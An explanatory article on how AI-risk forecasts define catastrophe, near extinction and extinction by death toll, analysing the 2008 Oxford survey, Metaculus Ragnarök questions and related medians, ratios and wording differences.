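# Death-toll thresholds in AI risk forecasts: catastrophe, near extinction and extinction

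## How a forecast question turns a disaster into a number

Forecasts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the probability that AI will kill some large share of humanity before a given date. Researchers collect them through surveys of specialists, tournaments whose participants debate one another and revise their estimates, and public websites where anyone can enter a number. Researchers have asked separately about smaller and larger death tolls since at least 2008, when a survey in Oxford used one million dead, one billion dead and extinction. Three thresholds have since become common: a tenth of humanity dead within five years, 95% of humanity gone within twenty-five years, and fewer than 5,000 people alive. The same person may give very different probabilities for the three.

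Public debate mostly doesn't specify a death-toll threshold. People in the AI industry share estimates of "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios adds that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. A researcher who says 10% and means extinction may well be more worried than a colleague who says 15% and means any collapse, but nobody can tell that from the numbers alone.

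Scholarly definitions are of limited help in writing forecast questions. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that extinction is too narrow a concept for the worst outcomes because it leaves out disasters that people survive. Her examples include a nuclear war after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. This definition makes a poor forecast question, though it may be the right one for deciding what to worry about. To settle the question, a judge would have to agree with the forecasters about what makes the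 future valuable and know that the loss was permanent. Greaves points out that an observer writing shortly after a takeover could not be sure that the regime would last.

Counting the living and the dead avoids most of this trouble, but it leaves out the regime that kills few people and never falls. A forecast question built on such a count needs a death toll, a time window for the deaths, a cause and a deadline. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that set these terms and so decide whether the question ends as yes or no. On Metaculus, a website that gathers and combines its users' forecasts, the user lbiii (2024) asks *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The title specifies a death toll that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, AI as the cause and 2100 as the deadline. It gives no time window, so the deaths could take place over one week or seventy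 years.

The cause is the hardest of the four to define. If a general launches nuclear missiles on the advice of a faulty AI system, a question writer may want to attribute the deaths to AI, even though the missiles killed the victims directly. The writer can borrow the "but-for" test from law, under which AI is a cause if the deaths would not have happened without it. People can still disagree when they apply this test. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), participants disagreed about how far AI's role extends. Some thought AI was so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others saw large risks unrelated to AI.

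The deadline matters because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so a later deadline can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. A p(doom) with no date could refer to the next decade or to the rest of time.

### The three lines in people

StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts the world population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, based on United Nations projections. The three death-toll thresholds below are calculated from that figure.

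| Line | People lost | People still alive | Share still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent line | 830 million | 7.47 billion | 90% |
| Near extinction | 7.885 billion | 415 million | 5% |
| Extinction line | all but 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.00006% |

Forecast questions usually define a global catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or a fall of a tenth in the population, within five years. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, more than the population of Europe, which is about 743 million according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED.

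Near extinction is a Metaculus term. Tamay Besiroglu wrote a series of questions about global disasters for the site in 2018, and defines near extinction in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* as an event that cuts the population by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within twenty-five.

The extinction line is the threshold at which humanity counts as extinct in a forecast question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the line was 5,000 people, few enough that they might not survive for long. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Like lbiii's question, this one has a deadline but no window.

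The thresholds for near extinction and extinction are close as percentages but far apart in numbers of survivors. If 95% of people died, 415 million would survive, which is 83,000 times the extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors. A Scientific American article describes a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99% of humanity and still leaves more than 800,000 people alive. That death toll is far beyond near extinction, but the number of survivors is still more than 160 times the extinction threshold. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of everyone now living to leave only 5,000.

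No disaster in history has come close to the near-extinction or extinction thresholds, and none clearly meets even the lowest, the death of 10% of the world's people within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests under Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of the world's people. But both took a few decades, and it is doubtful, according to the post, that anything in recorded history would qualify within five years. The 1918 influenza killed most of its victims within about two years, but the usual estimates of its death toll run from under 20 million to about 100 million, or roughly 1% to 6% of the about 1.8 billion people then alive.

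### Ten percent of what

People who write about these forecasts tend to shorten the lowest line to "10% of humanity dies". The full questions differ, and the differences come to hundreds of millions of lives, because people are born and die in large numbers in any five years. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024) gives UN estimates of 132.41 million births and 62.39 million deaths for 2024. At those rates five ordinary years bring 662 million births and 312 million deaths, and the population grows by 350 million. (Births have hardly moved since: the Turkish newspaper report Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* takes a figure of about 132.5 million for 2026 from the same UN projections.)

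Besiroglu's questions concern the size of the population. Posting as Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, he offered forecasters a question that names no cause and counts a fall during any period of five years. Starting from 8.30 billion, the population would have to drop to 7.47 billion. Without a disaster it would have grown to 8.65 billion, so the disaster has to make up the growth as well as the fall:

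830 million + 350 million = 1.18 billion extra deaths.

This assumes that births continue as before, which they surely would not in a disaster of that size. If births stopped entirely for the five years, the requirement would drop to 518 million extra deaths. The true requirement lies between these two figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a different wording in its 2026 survey, which counts deaths within a fixed group: a catastrophe has happened if, of everyone living when a five-year period begins, more than a tenth are dead when it closes. New births no longer matter. Ordinary deaths do, if one takes the sentence literally, because 312 million people would die in those five years anyway:

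830 million − 312 million = 518 million extra deaths.

The exact number is slightly higher because some of the 312 million are infants born after the period began. Ordinary deaths therefore account for almost four of the ten percentage points, even without a disaster.

A third wording counts only the people whom the named cause kills. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers of the 2022 tournament, uses this wording in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, where he says each of the tournament's catastrophe questions was about the likelihood that a given risk would lead to the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. This wording requires 830 million deaths from that cause. A few tens of millions of the victims might have died of something else within the five years, so the number of extra deaths is nearer 0.8 billion.

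The most demanding of these wordings therefore requires more than twice as many extra deaths as the least demanding, about 1.2 billion against 0.5 billion. The number of extra deaths required also changes with time. StatisticsTimes reports a UN projection of 122.9 million deaths in 2100, when the United Nations (2024) expects a world population of around 10.2 billion. At that rate, about 6% of the population would die over five years without a disaster. Read literally, the 2026 wording would then require extra deaths equal to only 4% of humanity, against a little over 6% today. The population-based wording would also become easier to meet, because the UN expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s and then shrink, which would account for part of the 10% fall.

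How much the wording matters depends on the disaster a forecaster has in mind. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to kill either a few million people or nearly everybody can give the same probability under each wording. For a war or pandemic that might kill around a billion, the answer could depend on the wording. Participants may also overlook the exact wording. Someone who took the 2026 question to mean "AI kills a tenth of humanity" was picturing 830 million deaths, whatever the question literally requires.

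### Nested events and the ratio between them

A disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive within five years of its start has also killed more than a tenth of humanity in that time, so every extinction defined this way is a catastrophe. Extinction therefore cannot be more probable than catastrophe, which also includes many disasters that kill far fewer people. Near extinction is a catastrophe by definition, because Besiroglu's first condition for it is that the disaster meets the ten percent threshold.

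If an extinction question has no time window, extinction can occur without a catastrophe. Suppose the population shrinks by just under 10% in every five-year period, perhaps because people in a world run by machines have very few children. No five-year period would cross the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, but the population would eventually fall below 5,000, the threshold for extinction.

Humanity could shrink to 5,000 people without ever losing a tenth of its population in five years, but this would take centuries. At a loss of just under 10% every five years, the population would halve in about 33 years, fall to 415 million after about 142 years and reach 5,000 after about 680. About 1.7 billion people would still be alive in 2100, so any path from today's population to 5,000 by then must include at least one five-year period in which the population drops by a tenth or more. If a question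 counts only people killed, humanity could die out somewhat sooner without meeting the threshold for catastrophe, because children who are never born do not count as killed. If all births stopped now, humanity would die out within about 120 years, the length of the longest human lives, and every death could be natural. But everyone alive in 2100 would be at least 73 years old, and there would be far more than 5,000 of them. So for the deadlines that forecasters usually get, any outcome that counts as extinction or near extinction also counts as a catastrophe.

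So a person who gives extinction by 2100 a higher probability than catastrophe by 2100 from the same cause has made a mistake. A group's combined forecasts can contain the same mistake even if no member makes it, because different people may answer the two questions. One commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warned that Metaculus forecasts on related questions can be fairly inconsistent for this reason.

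Nesting also makes it possible to compare the two forecasts by division. The extinction-to-catastrophe ratio is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe from the same cause by the same date. For a cause X and a date T:

ratio = P(extinction from X by T) ÷ P(catastrophe from X by T)

If every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, the probability of both is the probability of extinction. The ratio of the extinction probability to the catastrophe probability is then a conditional forecast, the probability of extinction by date T assuming that a catastrophe has happened by date T. Suppose a person puts catastrophe at 10% and extinction at 2%. The ratio is 0.2, so if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the deadline, this person sees an 80% chance that at least 5,000 people will still be alive then.

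Because of the deadline, the ratio somewhat understates the chance that a catastrophe eventually ends in extinction. If a catastrophe begins in 2097 and the last survivors die in 2110, the catastrophe counts in the denominator but the extinction doesn't count in the numerator. The ratio also doesn't show how many people survive in the other four futures. A world of 6,000 people and a world of seven billion both fall between the two thresholds, so they count the same. If near extinction is used in the numerator, the dividing point moves from 5,000 survivors up to 415 million.

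## The 2008 Oxford survey: one million dead, one billion dead, extinction

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a July 2008 survey of people who attended a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Participants gave their best guesses of the chance that each of eight hazards, including wars, pandemics and superintelligent AI, would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100.

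Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal and don't report how many people answered or what fields they worked in, although an appendix plots the individual answers as dots. The conference drew speakers from many disciplines. The abstracts in *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) include talks by Peter Taylor on how insurers model catastrophes and by Christopher Wills on ecological diversity. In a footnote to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) describes the respondents as mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks, and warns that their views may not represent those of experts in general. An expert on insurance or evolution has no special knowledge of AI, so the AI figures are mostly the guesses of well-informed outsiders. The respondents had also chosen to attend a four-day conference on global disaster, and may have worried about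 it more than their colleagues did.

### The median answers

The table gives the medians from Sandberg and Bostrom's report. The last column divides the extinction median by the median for a billion deaths.

| Hazard, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
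| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
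| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | |

AI is the only hazard whose median probability is no lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. For natural pandemics, the median falls by a factor of 100, from 5% for a billion deaths to 0.05% for extinction. For wars, it falls from 30% to 4%. The median halves for the two nanotechnology hazards, which involve hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule.

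There are good reasons to expect the probabilities for the older hazards to fall steeply as the death toll rises. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) points out that a very lethal pathogen tends to kill its hosts before they can spread it, and that humans are numerous, live all over the world and can respond to a threat. The report also considers it unlikely that blast, fire and radiation would kill the whole population of either the United States or Russia, even in an all-out nuclear war. Pathogens and warheads also don't pursue survivors. Respondents may have thought that a superintelligent AI capable of killing a billion people could go on to kill the rest, but Sandberg and Bostrom report no reasons for the estimates.

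The rows count deaths differently, which affects the lower death tolls. The rows for AI, wars and nuclear terrorism count everyone killed over the whole period, so many separate incidents could add up to a million deaths, while the rows for pandemics and nanotech accidents count only the single biggest event. The AI row also covers only superintelligent AI, and the survey had no row for deadly accidents caused by less capable systems.

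### What the two fives can mean

In the AI row, the median estimate is 5% both for at least a billion deaths and for extinction. Each median is the middle answer to its own question, and the person who gave the middle answer for a billion deaths may not be the person who gave it for extinction. If the row were one person's forecast, it would mean a 5% chance that AI kills between a million and a billion people, a 5% chance that it kills everyone, and no chance of anything in between, which probably nobody at the conference believed.

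Five invented respondents show how far the medians can mislead:

| Respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | That person's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| B | 2% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| D | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| E | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |

Both medians are 5%, as in the survey, yet four of the five people think an AI disaster with a billion deaths would probably leave survivors. Only C thinks it would certainly end in extinction. In a group this small, one person's answer can change the result a lot. If C lowered the extinction estimate from 5% to 2%, the extinction median would also drop to 2%, and the ratio of the medians would fall from 1 to 0.4.

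If everyone answered both questions, and nobody rated extinction as more likely than a billion deaths, the equal medians show only that at least one respondent gave the same figure for both. Even that respondent may have been rounding, since people who guess at small probabilities tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%. Someone who leaned towards 6% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction could easily have written 5% for both.

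Sandberg and Bostrom also mention that they left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". Suppose nine people receive the AI question. Five answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four leave it blank because they consider superintelligence a fantasy. The median of the five answers is 5%, but if the blanks count as zeros, the median of all nine is 1%. Blanks could also distort the ratio of the extinction median to the billion-death median. A respondent who thought AI might kill a billion people but could never kill everyone might have filled in the first figure and skipped the second. Enough such blanks would raise the extinction median without changing the billion-death median.

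Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and expect many cognitive biases to have affected them. They name the availability heuristic, which leads people to overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". Another is unpacking bias, the tendency to assign more probability to a broad event when it is split into named parts, as their questionnaire did by splitting human extinction into eight. The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, close to the 19% that respondents gave for extinction from any cause, although the sum counts nuclear war twice, in its own row and under wars. This leaves little probability for dangers missing from the list, yet respondents suggested plenty when invited to, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and physics experiments.

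The AI row still has some value despite these problems. Rounding and a few odd answers could turn a ratio of 0.4 into 1, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between AI and natural pandemics, where the ratio is 0.01. The respondents who answered seem to have thought that if AI ever killed a billion people, it would be unusually likely to cause human extinction. The exact ratio of 1 deserves little weight, including in comparisons with later surveys.

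Later writers mostly left out the lower death tolls. An older version of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* repeats the warning to take the results with a grain of salt but prints only the extinction column, so its readers could not see that the AI medians for one billion dead and for extinction were equal. Vice cites only the 19% estimate for extinction, as the result of "a 2008 survey of experts".

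### Ten million dead or ten trillion dollars

Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain why they chose a million and a billion. They also don't say over what period the deaths must occur, or how few survivors would count as extinction. A billion people were about 15% of the world population in 2008 and are about 12% today. They would be slightly less than 10% of the 10.2 billion people the United Nations expects in 2100. As the population grows, a fixed death toll becomes a smaller share of humanity and therefore an easier threshold to meet.

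Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the organizers launched on the first evening of the conference. In its introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They exclude a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes it. They deliberately leave the definition vague between these points because they see no need for a precise cut-off "at this stage".

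The vagueness suited a book about the whole range of large risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic wanted researchers to compare asteroids, pandemics and wars so that society would not focus on one or two fashionable dangers. They sort risks by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects them). A global catastrophe has a global or multi-generational scope and an intensity that is at least "endurable", their term for significant harm that doesn't completely destroy quality of life. Existential risks, which threaten extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, are the most severe global catastrophic risks. A judge could not use this scheme to settle a forecast question, and Bostrom and Cirkovic did not design it for that. Even the survey's lowest death toll, one million, falls in the range they left vague.

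Baum's (2009) review of the book simplifies the definition's range to a minimum of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages. The ten percent threshold is 68 times that death toll, since a tenth of humanity in 2008 was about 680 million people. Bostrom and Cirkovic count the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars among past global catastrophes, but none of these reached the ten percent threshold.

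### A tenth of the world's population

Other writers before 2018 either used a much higher number than 10 million or avoided numbers. In 1999 Atkinson proposed a threshold of a quarter of humanity dead. In a GiveWell (2015) blog post, the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project said its interest covered disasters that kill "a significant fraction of the world's population". The same year, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization, published a report on risks that could make civilization collapse. Its definition of collapse, quoted by Common Dreams (2015), requires a "drastic decrease in human population size" and in political, economic and social complexity, but gives no figure.

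The foundation's next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), did contain a figure. It defines a global catastrophic risk as events or processes that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact" (quoted in ScienceAlert). Two years later, Besiroglu used a tenth in his Metaculus questions.

A threshold of about a tenth of humanity has some historical support. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the report, said in HuffPost on the day of publication that the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in twenty, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six. A tenth lies between these estimates. It excludes everything in living memory but includes disasters that have happened, so Farquhar could write that events had killed more than a tenth of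 humanity before "and could again". *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (Meyer, 2016) also counts only two events on this scale in two thousand years, both plagues. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016), published a few months after the 2016 report, described the death of 10% of humanity as something the present generation has never experienced directly.

These comparisons make a tenth a sensible choice, but an eighth would also fall between the influenza and the plagues, and Farquhar's article gives no reason for preferring a tenth. The Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, which shares most of its authors with the 2016 one, finds no precedent in the last few thousand years for the death of more than 20% of the world's people, and concludes that nobody can easily know how civilization would respond to such a loss. If a threshold is meant to mark the limit of historical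 experience, a fifth would do better than a tenth. The report doesn't propose a fifth as a definition, however, and it remains neutral on whether society would recover from all but the most severe catastrophes.

The publicity for the 2016 report confused human extinction with the report's stated subject, disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The best-known statistic, which Meyer reported, was that the average American is over five times likelier to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. It relies on the 0.1% annual risk of extinction that the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed when weighing future costs against present ones. Farquhar's article switches between the two kinds of disaster without noting the difference.

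The one-tenth threshold also did not become standard among researchers straight away. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) still refers to scenarios that could kill "a significant portion of the human population".

The 2016 definition would have needed more work to serve as a forecast question. "Approximately" leaves it unclear whether a death toll of 9% counts, and "comparable impact" would include disasters that can't be judged by counting deaths. The definition also has no time window, so deaths spread over a century would count the same as deaths within a single year.

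## Metaculus: ten percent dead, then ninety-five percent

Besiroglu's questions supplied what the 2016 definition lacked: an exact percentage, a time window and a deadline. He named the series Ragnarök, after the end of the world in Norse mythology. Posting as Tamay, he opened the first question on 11 October 2018, and by January 2019 forecasters could answer three linked questions about AI:

1. Will the human population fall by at least 10% in any period of five years or less before 2100?
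2. If it does, will AI be the cause?
3. If AI causes such a catastrophe, will the population fall by at least 95% within twenty-five years?

The rules for the ten percent question cover people "on Earth, and possibly elsewhere", so settlers on Mars would count towards the total. AI counts as the cause if the catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". "Principally" is a stricter test than asking whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI. If a war began on a faulty AI system's advice, a judge could decide that the catastrophe resulted principally from the missiles or from the general who launched them. "Deployment" is a broad term that seems to include an AI weapon working exactly as its owner intended, although the question's title mentions only an AI "failure-mode". Forecasters who read only the title may leave deliberate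 attacks out of their estimates.

The scheduled resolution date for the 95% question about AI is also too early for the rules. The rules for near extinction allow twenty-five years for the population to fall by 95%, so a catastrophe that began in 2095 could still qualify in 2120. But the AI question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is scheduled to resolve on 15 June 2101. The equivalent question about risks outside the named categories, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), is scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2124, which leaves the full twenty-five years. Metaculus could postpone the earlier date, but a forecaster who takes it at face value has a reason to give a slightly lower probability for AI.

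### Multiplying the chain

The probability that AI causes near extinction is the product of the three answers:

P(AI near extinction) = P(10% fall) × P(AI is the cause, given a 10% fall) × P(95% fall, given an AI catastrophe)

In August 2025 the median forecast was 35% for a ten percent fall and 22% for the step from an AI catastrophe to near extinction. For AI as the cause, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) had a median of 28%. So:

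0.35 × 0.28 × 0.22 = 0.022, or about 2.2%

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, the population falls by ten percent in 350. AI causes the fall in 98 of those, and in about 22 of the 98 the population falls by 95%. The answer to the 95% question is also a ratio of the kind described earlier, but for near extinction instead of extinction. Metaculus users forecast this ratio directly, so it doesn't have to be calculated by dividing one group's median by another's.

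Multiplying the medians or averages of the three questions ignores the fact that someone who fears AI will tend to give high answers to all three. Suppose half the forecasters are calm and answer 10%, 10% and 10%, while the other half are alarmed and answer 60%, 60% and 90%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 0.1% for the calm half and 32% for the alarmed half, for an average of 16%. Averaging each question first and then multiplying gives 35% × 35% × 50%, or only 6%.

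These invented answers are fairly close to the real spread. In August 2025 the middle half of forecasts ranged from 10% to 60% on the ten percent question and from 13% to 54% on AI as the cause. The 2.2% therefore doesn't represent any particular forecaster's view, and it may be well below the average we would get by first multiplying each forecaster's own answers together.

### The weighted forecasts of 2022 and 2023

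Besiroglu's summary post, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, uses Metaculus's weighted forecast instead of these medians. The forecast gives more weight to users with a good record, typically over many hundreds of questions that have already ended. According to a commenter on the post, it also corrects for calibration, which is how closely people's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Besiroglu published the post in February 2021 and replaced the numbers in June 2022 and September 2023.

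| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, June 2022 | Near extinction, June 2022 | Catastrophe, Sept 2023 | Near extinction, Sept 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 1.56% | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 0.06% | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 0.07% | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 0.11% | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | not given | 0.62% | not given |
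| Climate change or geo-engineering | 0.51% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| At least one, if independent (calculated here) | 9.3% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 3.7% |

Both AI forecasts roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, so the ratio between them hardly changed, going from 0.51 to 0.55. In the weighted forecasts, an AI catastrophe had become much more likely, but the chance that it would leave fewer than one person in twenty alive was still about even. The 2023 ratio was 0.02 for nuclear war and 0.05 for biotechnology. Like the Oxford respondents in 2008, Metaculus users judged AI far more likely than a war or a pathogen to go on killing once it had killed a great many people. Only nanotechnology had a similar ratio, but its two forecasts were so small that rounding could account for much of it.

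The last row of the table differs from the totals in the post. Besiroglu writes that if the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 17% and the chance of near extinction about 1.9%. Multiplying together the chances that each disaster does not happen, then subtracting the result from one, gives 12.2% and 3.7% for the September 2023 figures. The 17% cannot be right for those figures, whether or not the risks are independent, because the chance of at least one disaster is never larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 12.7%.

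The mismatch probably arose because Besiroglu updated the table but left older sentences in place. The 1.9% matches the June 2022 column. His remark that AI is at least five times as likely to cause near extinction as all the other risks combined also fits that column, because the multiple was 5 in June 2022 but almost 13 in September 2023. Another sentence names nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely sources of a major catastrophe. It fits neither table, because AI leads both, and it may date from the original post. An audio version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* includes some of the original figures, such as a 4.18% chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The 17% doesn't match either table, and its origin is unclear.

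Independence is a doubtful assumption, as Besiroglu acknowledges, because one catastrophe could make another worse. The assumption matters little for near extinction, where AI accounts for almost all of the total.

### Do the causes add up?

In May 2021 a commenter, Benjamin Todd, noticed that the separate risks in the post added up to about 14%. He took the weighted forecast for a ten percent fall in population from any cause to be about the same, and wondered whether forecasters gave almost no probability to a catastrophe from an unknown source. A commenter who worked with Metaculus, christianM, replied that the weighted forecast for any cause was above 14%, which left some probability for unknown sources. Todd also suggested a question about causes missing from the list, and Metaculus had questions on "other risk" by the end of that year.

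Another commenter, MichaelA, pointed out that the probabilities for individual causes need not add up to the probability for any cause, even if forecasters are consistent. A nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would each count as a catastrophe by 2100, but the question about any cause would resolve "yes" only once.

The plain medians are less consistent with each other than the weighted forecasts are. At one point the medians for the seven possible causes of a catastrophe added up to 132%: AI 34%, nuclear war 30%, biotechnology 27%, other risks 21%, natural pandemics 11%, climate change 6% and nanotechnology 3%. Some of the excess could come from a century with two catastrophes or a disaster with two main causes, but much of it probably arises because different groups of people answer each question. Someone with strong views on pathogens may answer the biotechnology question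 and skip the rest. Scaling all seven shares down to total 100% lowers AI's share from 34% to 26% and shrinks every AI chain by about a quarter.

### The fall of the 95% forecast

The forecasts moved differently after 2023. In September 2024, the median probability that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would lead to near extinction was 65%, according to Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. It was 68% in October and 22% less than a year later. The table shows the plain medians over time, and its last two columns give their products.

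| Date | 10% fall | AI is the cause | 95% fall after an AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe | AI near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Autumn 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.8% |

Between October 2024 and August 2025, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe barely changed, while the implied chance of near extinction fell by about 70%. Taken at face value, this means forecasters thought AI was about as likely as before to kill a tenth of humanity, but now expected billions of people to survive in most of those cases. Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, catastrophe had become more likely in the weighted forecasts, while the ratio of near extinction to catastrophe had stayed about the same.

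The median fell to 57% and then to 50%, when the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 87.5%. It was down to 20% in September 2025 but had risen back to 30% by November, with 309 forecasters. The newest figure for AI as the cause is 25%, from 468 forecasters in June 2026, which is slightly lower than the one in the table. Combining it with the autumn 2025 answers to the other two questions gives about a 2.6% chance of near extinction.

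Nobody seems to have given a reason for the fall. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might influence a forecast, and in autumn 2025 the list for the 95% question was still empty. The corresponding forecast for biological catastrophes fell only from 8% in September 2024 to 7% a year later, so the cause was mostly specific to AI. Forecasters may really have changed their minds, perhaps because they started to picture AI catastrophes as wars, engineered pandemics or infrastructure failures, in which AI does enormous damage but doesn't go on to kill the survivors.

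A small change in who answered may also explain the drop in the median. A range of 15% to 87.5% means that a quarter of the forecasters thought near extinction unlikely and another quarter thought it very likely. When forecasters are this divided, few answers lie near the middle, so a few new answers can move the median a lot. In October 2024, when Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* had 226 answers to the 95% question, the median was 68% and the mean 60%. With 230 forecasters, the median on Metaculus was 57% and the mean 55.5%. The median had dropped by eleven points and the mean by less than five, with only four more forecasters. Some earlier forecasters may have revised their answers too, but a shift in the whole crowd's opinion would have moved the mean further.

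The 79 people who joined later, between the counts of 230 and 309 forecasters, could account for the rest of the fall. The unweighted median of 309 answers is the 155th. If all 79 newcomers answered below 30%, the median could fall to 30% without any of the original 230 changing their minds, as long as 76 of them, about a third, were already at or below that number. This is quite possible, since the lower quartile was 15%. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones, which makes such a fall easier. The newcomers probably didn't all give low answers, so the fall may well have come from both new forecasters and revised opinions.

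The fall is therefore poor evidence that people now expect AI disasters to leave more survivors. It is better evidence that the high figures of 2024 were unstable. The 68% reflected the balance between two camps rather than a settled community view.

### The separate question on extinction

The Ragnarök questions stop at a death toll of 95%, but the most active Metaculus question on the subject, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), covers extinction from any cause. In autumn 2025 it had between 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters, almost six times as many as the 95% question about AI. The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports a forecast of 0.3%, a later reader found 0.5%, and the site displayed 1% in October and November 2025.

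The blog post compares the 0.3% with the near-extinction forecasts implied by the Ragnarök series and says that Metaculus forecasts "seem to contradict each other". The implied forecasts were 12.16% using the plain medians and 3.66% using the weighted forecasts. The 3.66% is the sum of the near-extinction figures in Besiroglu's table for September 2023.

The forecasts are consistent with one another because near extinction can leave up to 415 million people alive, while extinction leaves nobody. If near extinction has a probability of 3.66% and extinction 0.3%, everyone dies by 2100 in about one in twelve near-extinction cases. With the 0.5% extinction figure and a near-extinction forecast of 3.5%, the share is one in seven. Some of the remaining cases could still end in extinction after 2100.

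Even if the forecasts are consistent, the plain medians of 0.3% for extinction and 12.16% for near extinction imply that only one near extinction in forty kills everyone before 2100. This might be reasonable for nuclear war, where the survivors would face hunger and cold but no enemy intent on finding them. It is much harder to accept for AI, which accounts for most of the near-extinction total. A system that had killed almost eight billion people, and still had the means and motive to continue, would have to stop or fail in nearly every case.

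Metaculus users don't appear to believe this when asked directly. On a related question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within twenty years if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying the weighted 3.66% by that chance gives an extinction risk of 0.8%, close to the 0.5% and 1% figures. Doing the same with the 12.16% gives 2.7%, nine times the forecast on jzima's question at the time. So the weighted forecasts fit a low extinction risk fairly well, but the plain medians do not.

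By autumn 2025 the gap had mostly closed. The AI chain had fallen to 2.8% and the extinction forecast had risen to 1%, which suggests that roughly a third of near extinctions would end in extinction. If the 1% is rounded, the fraction could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

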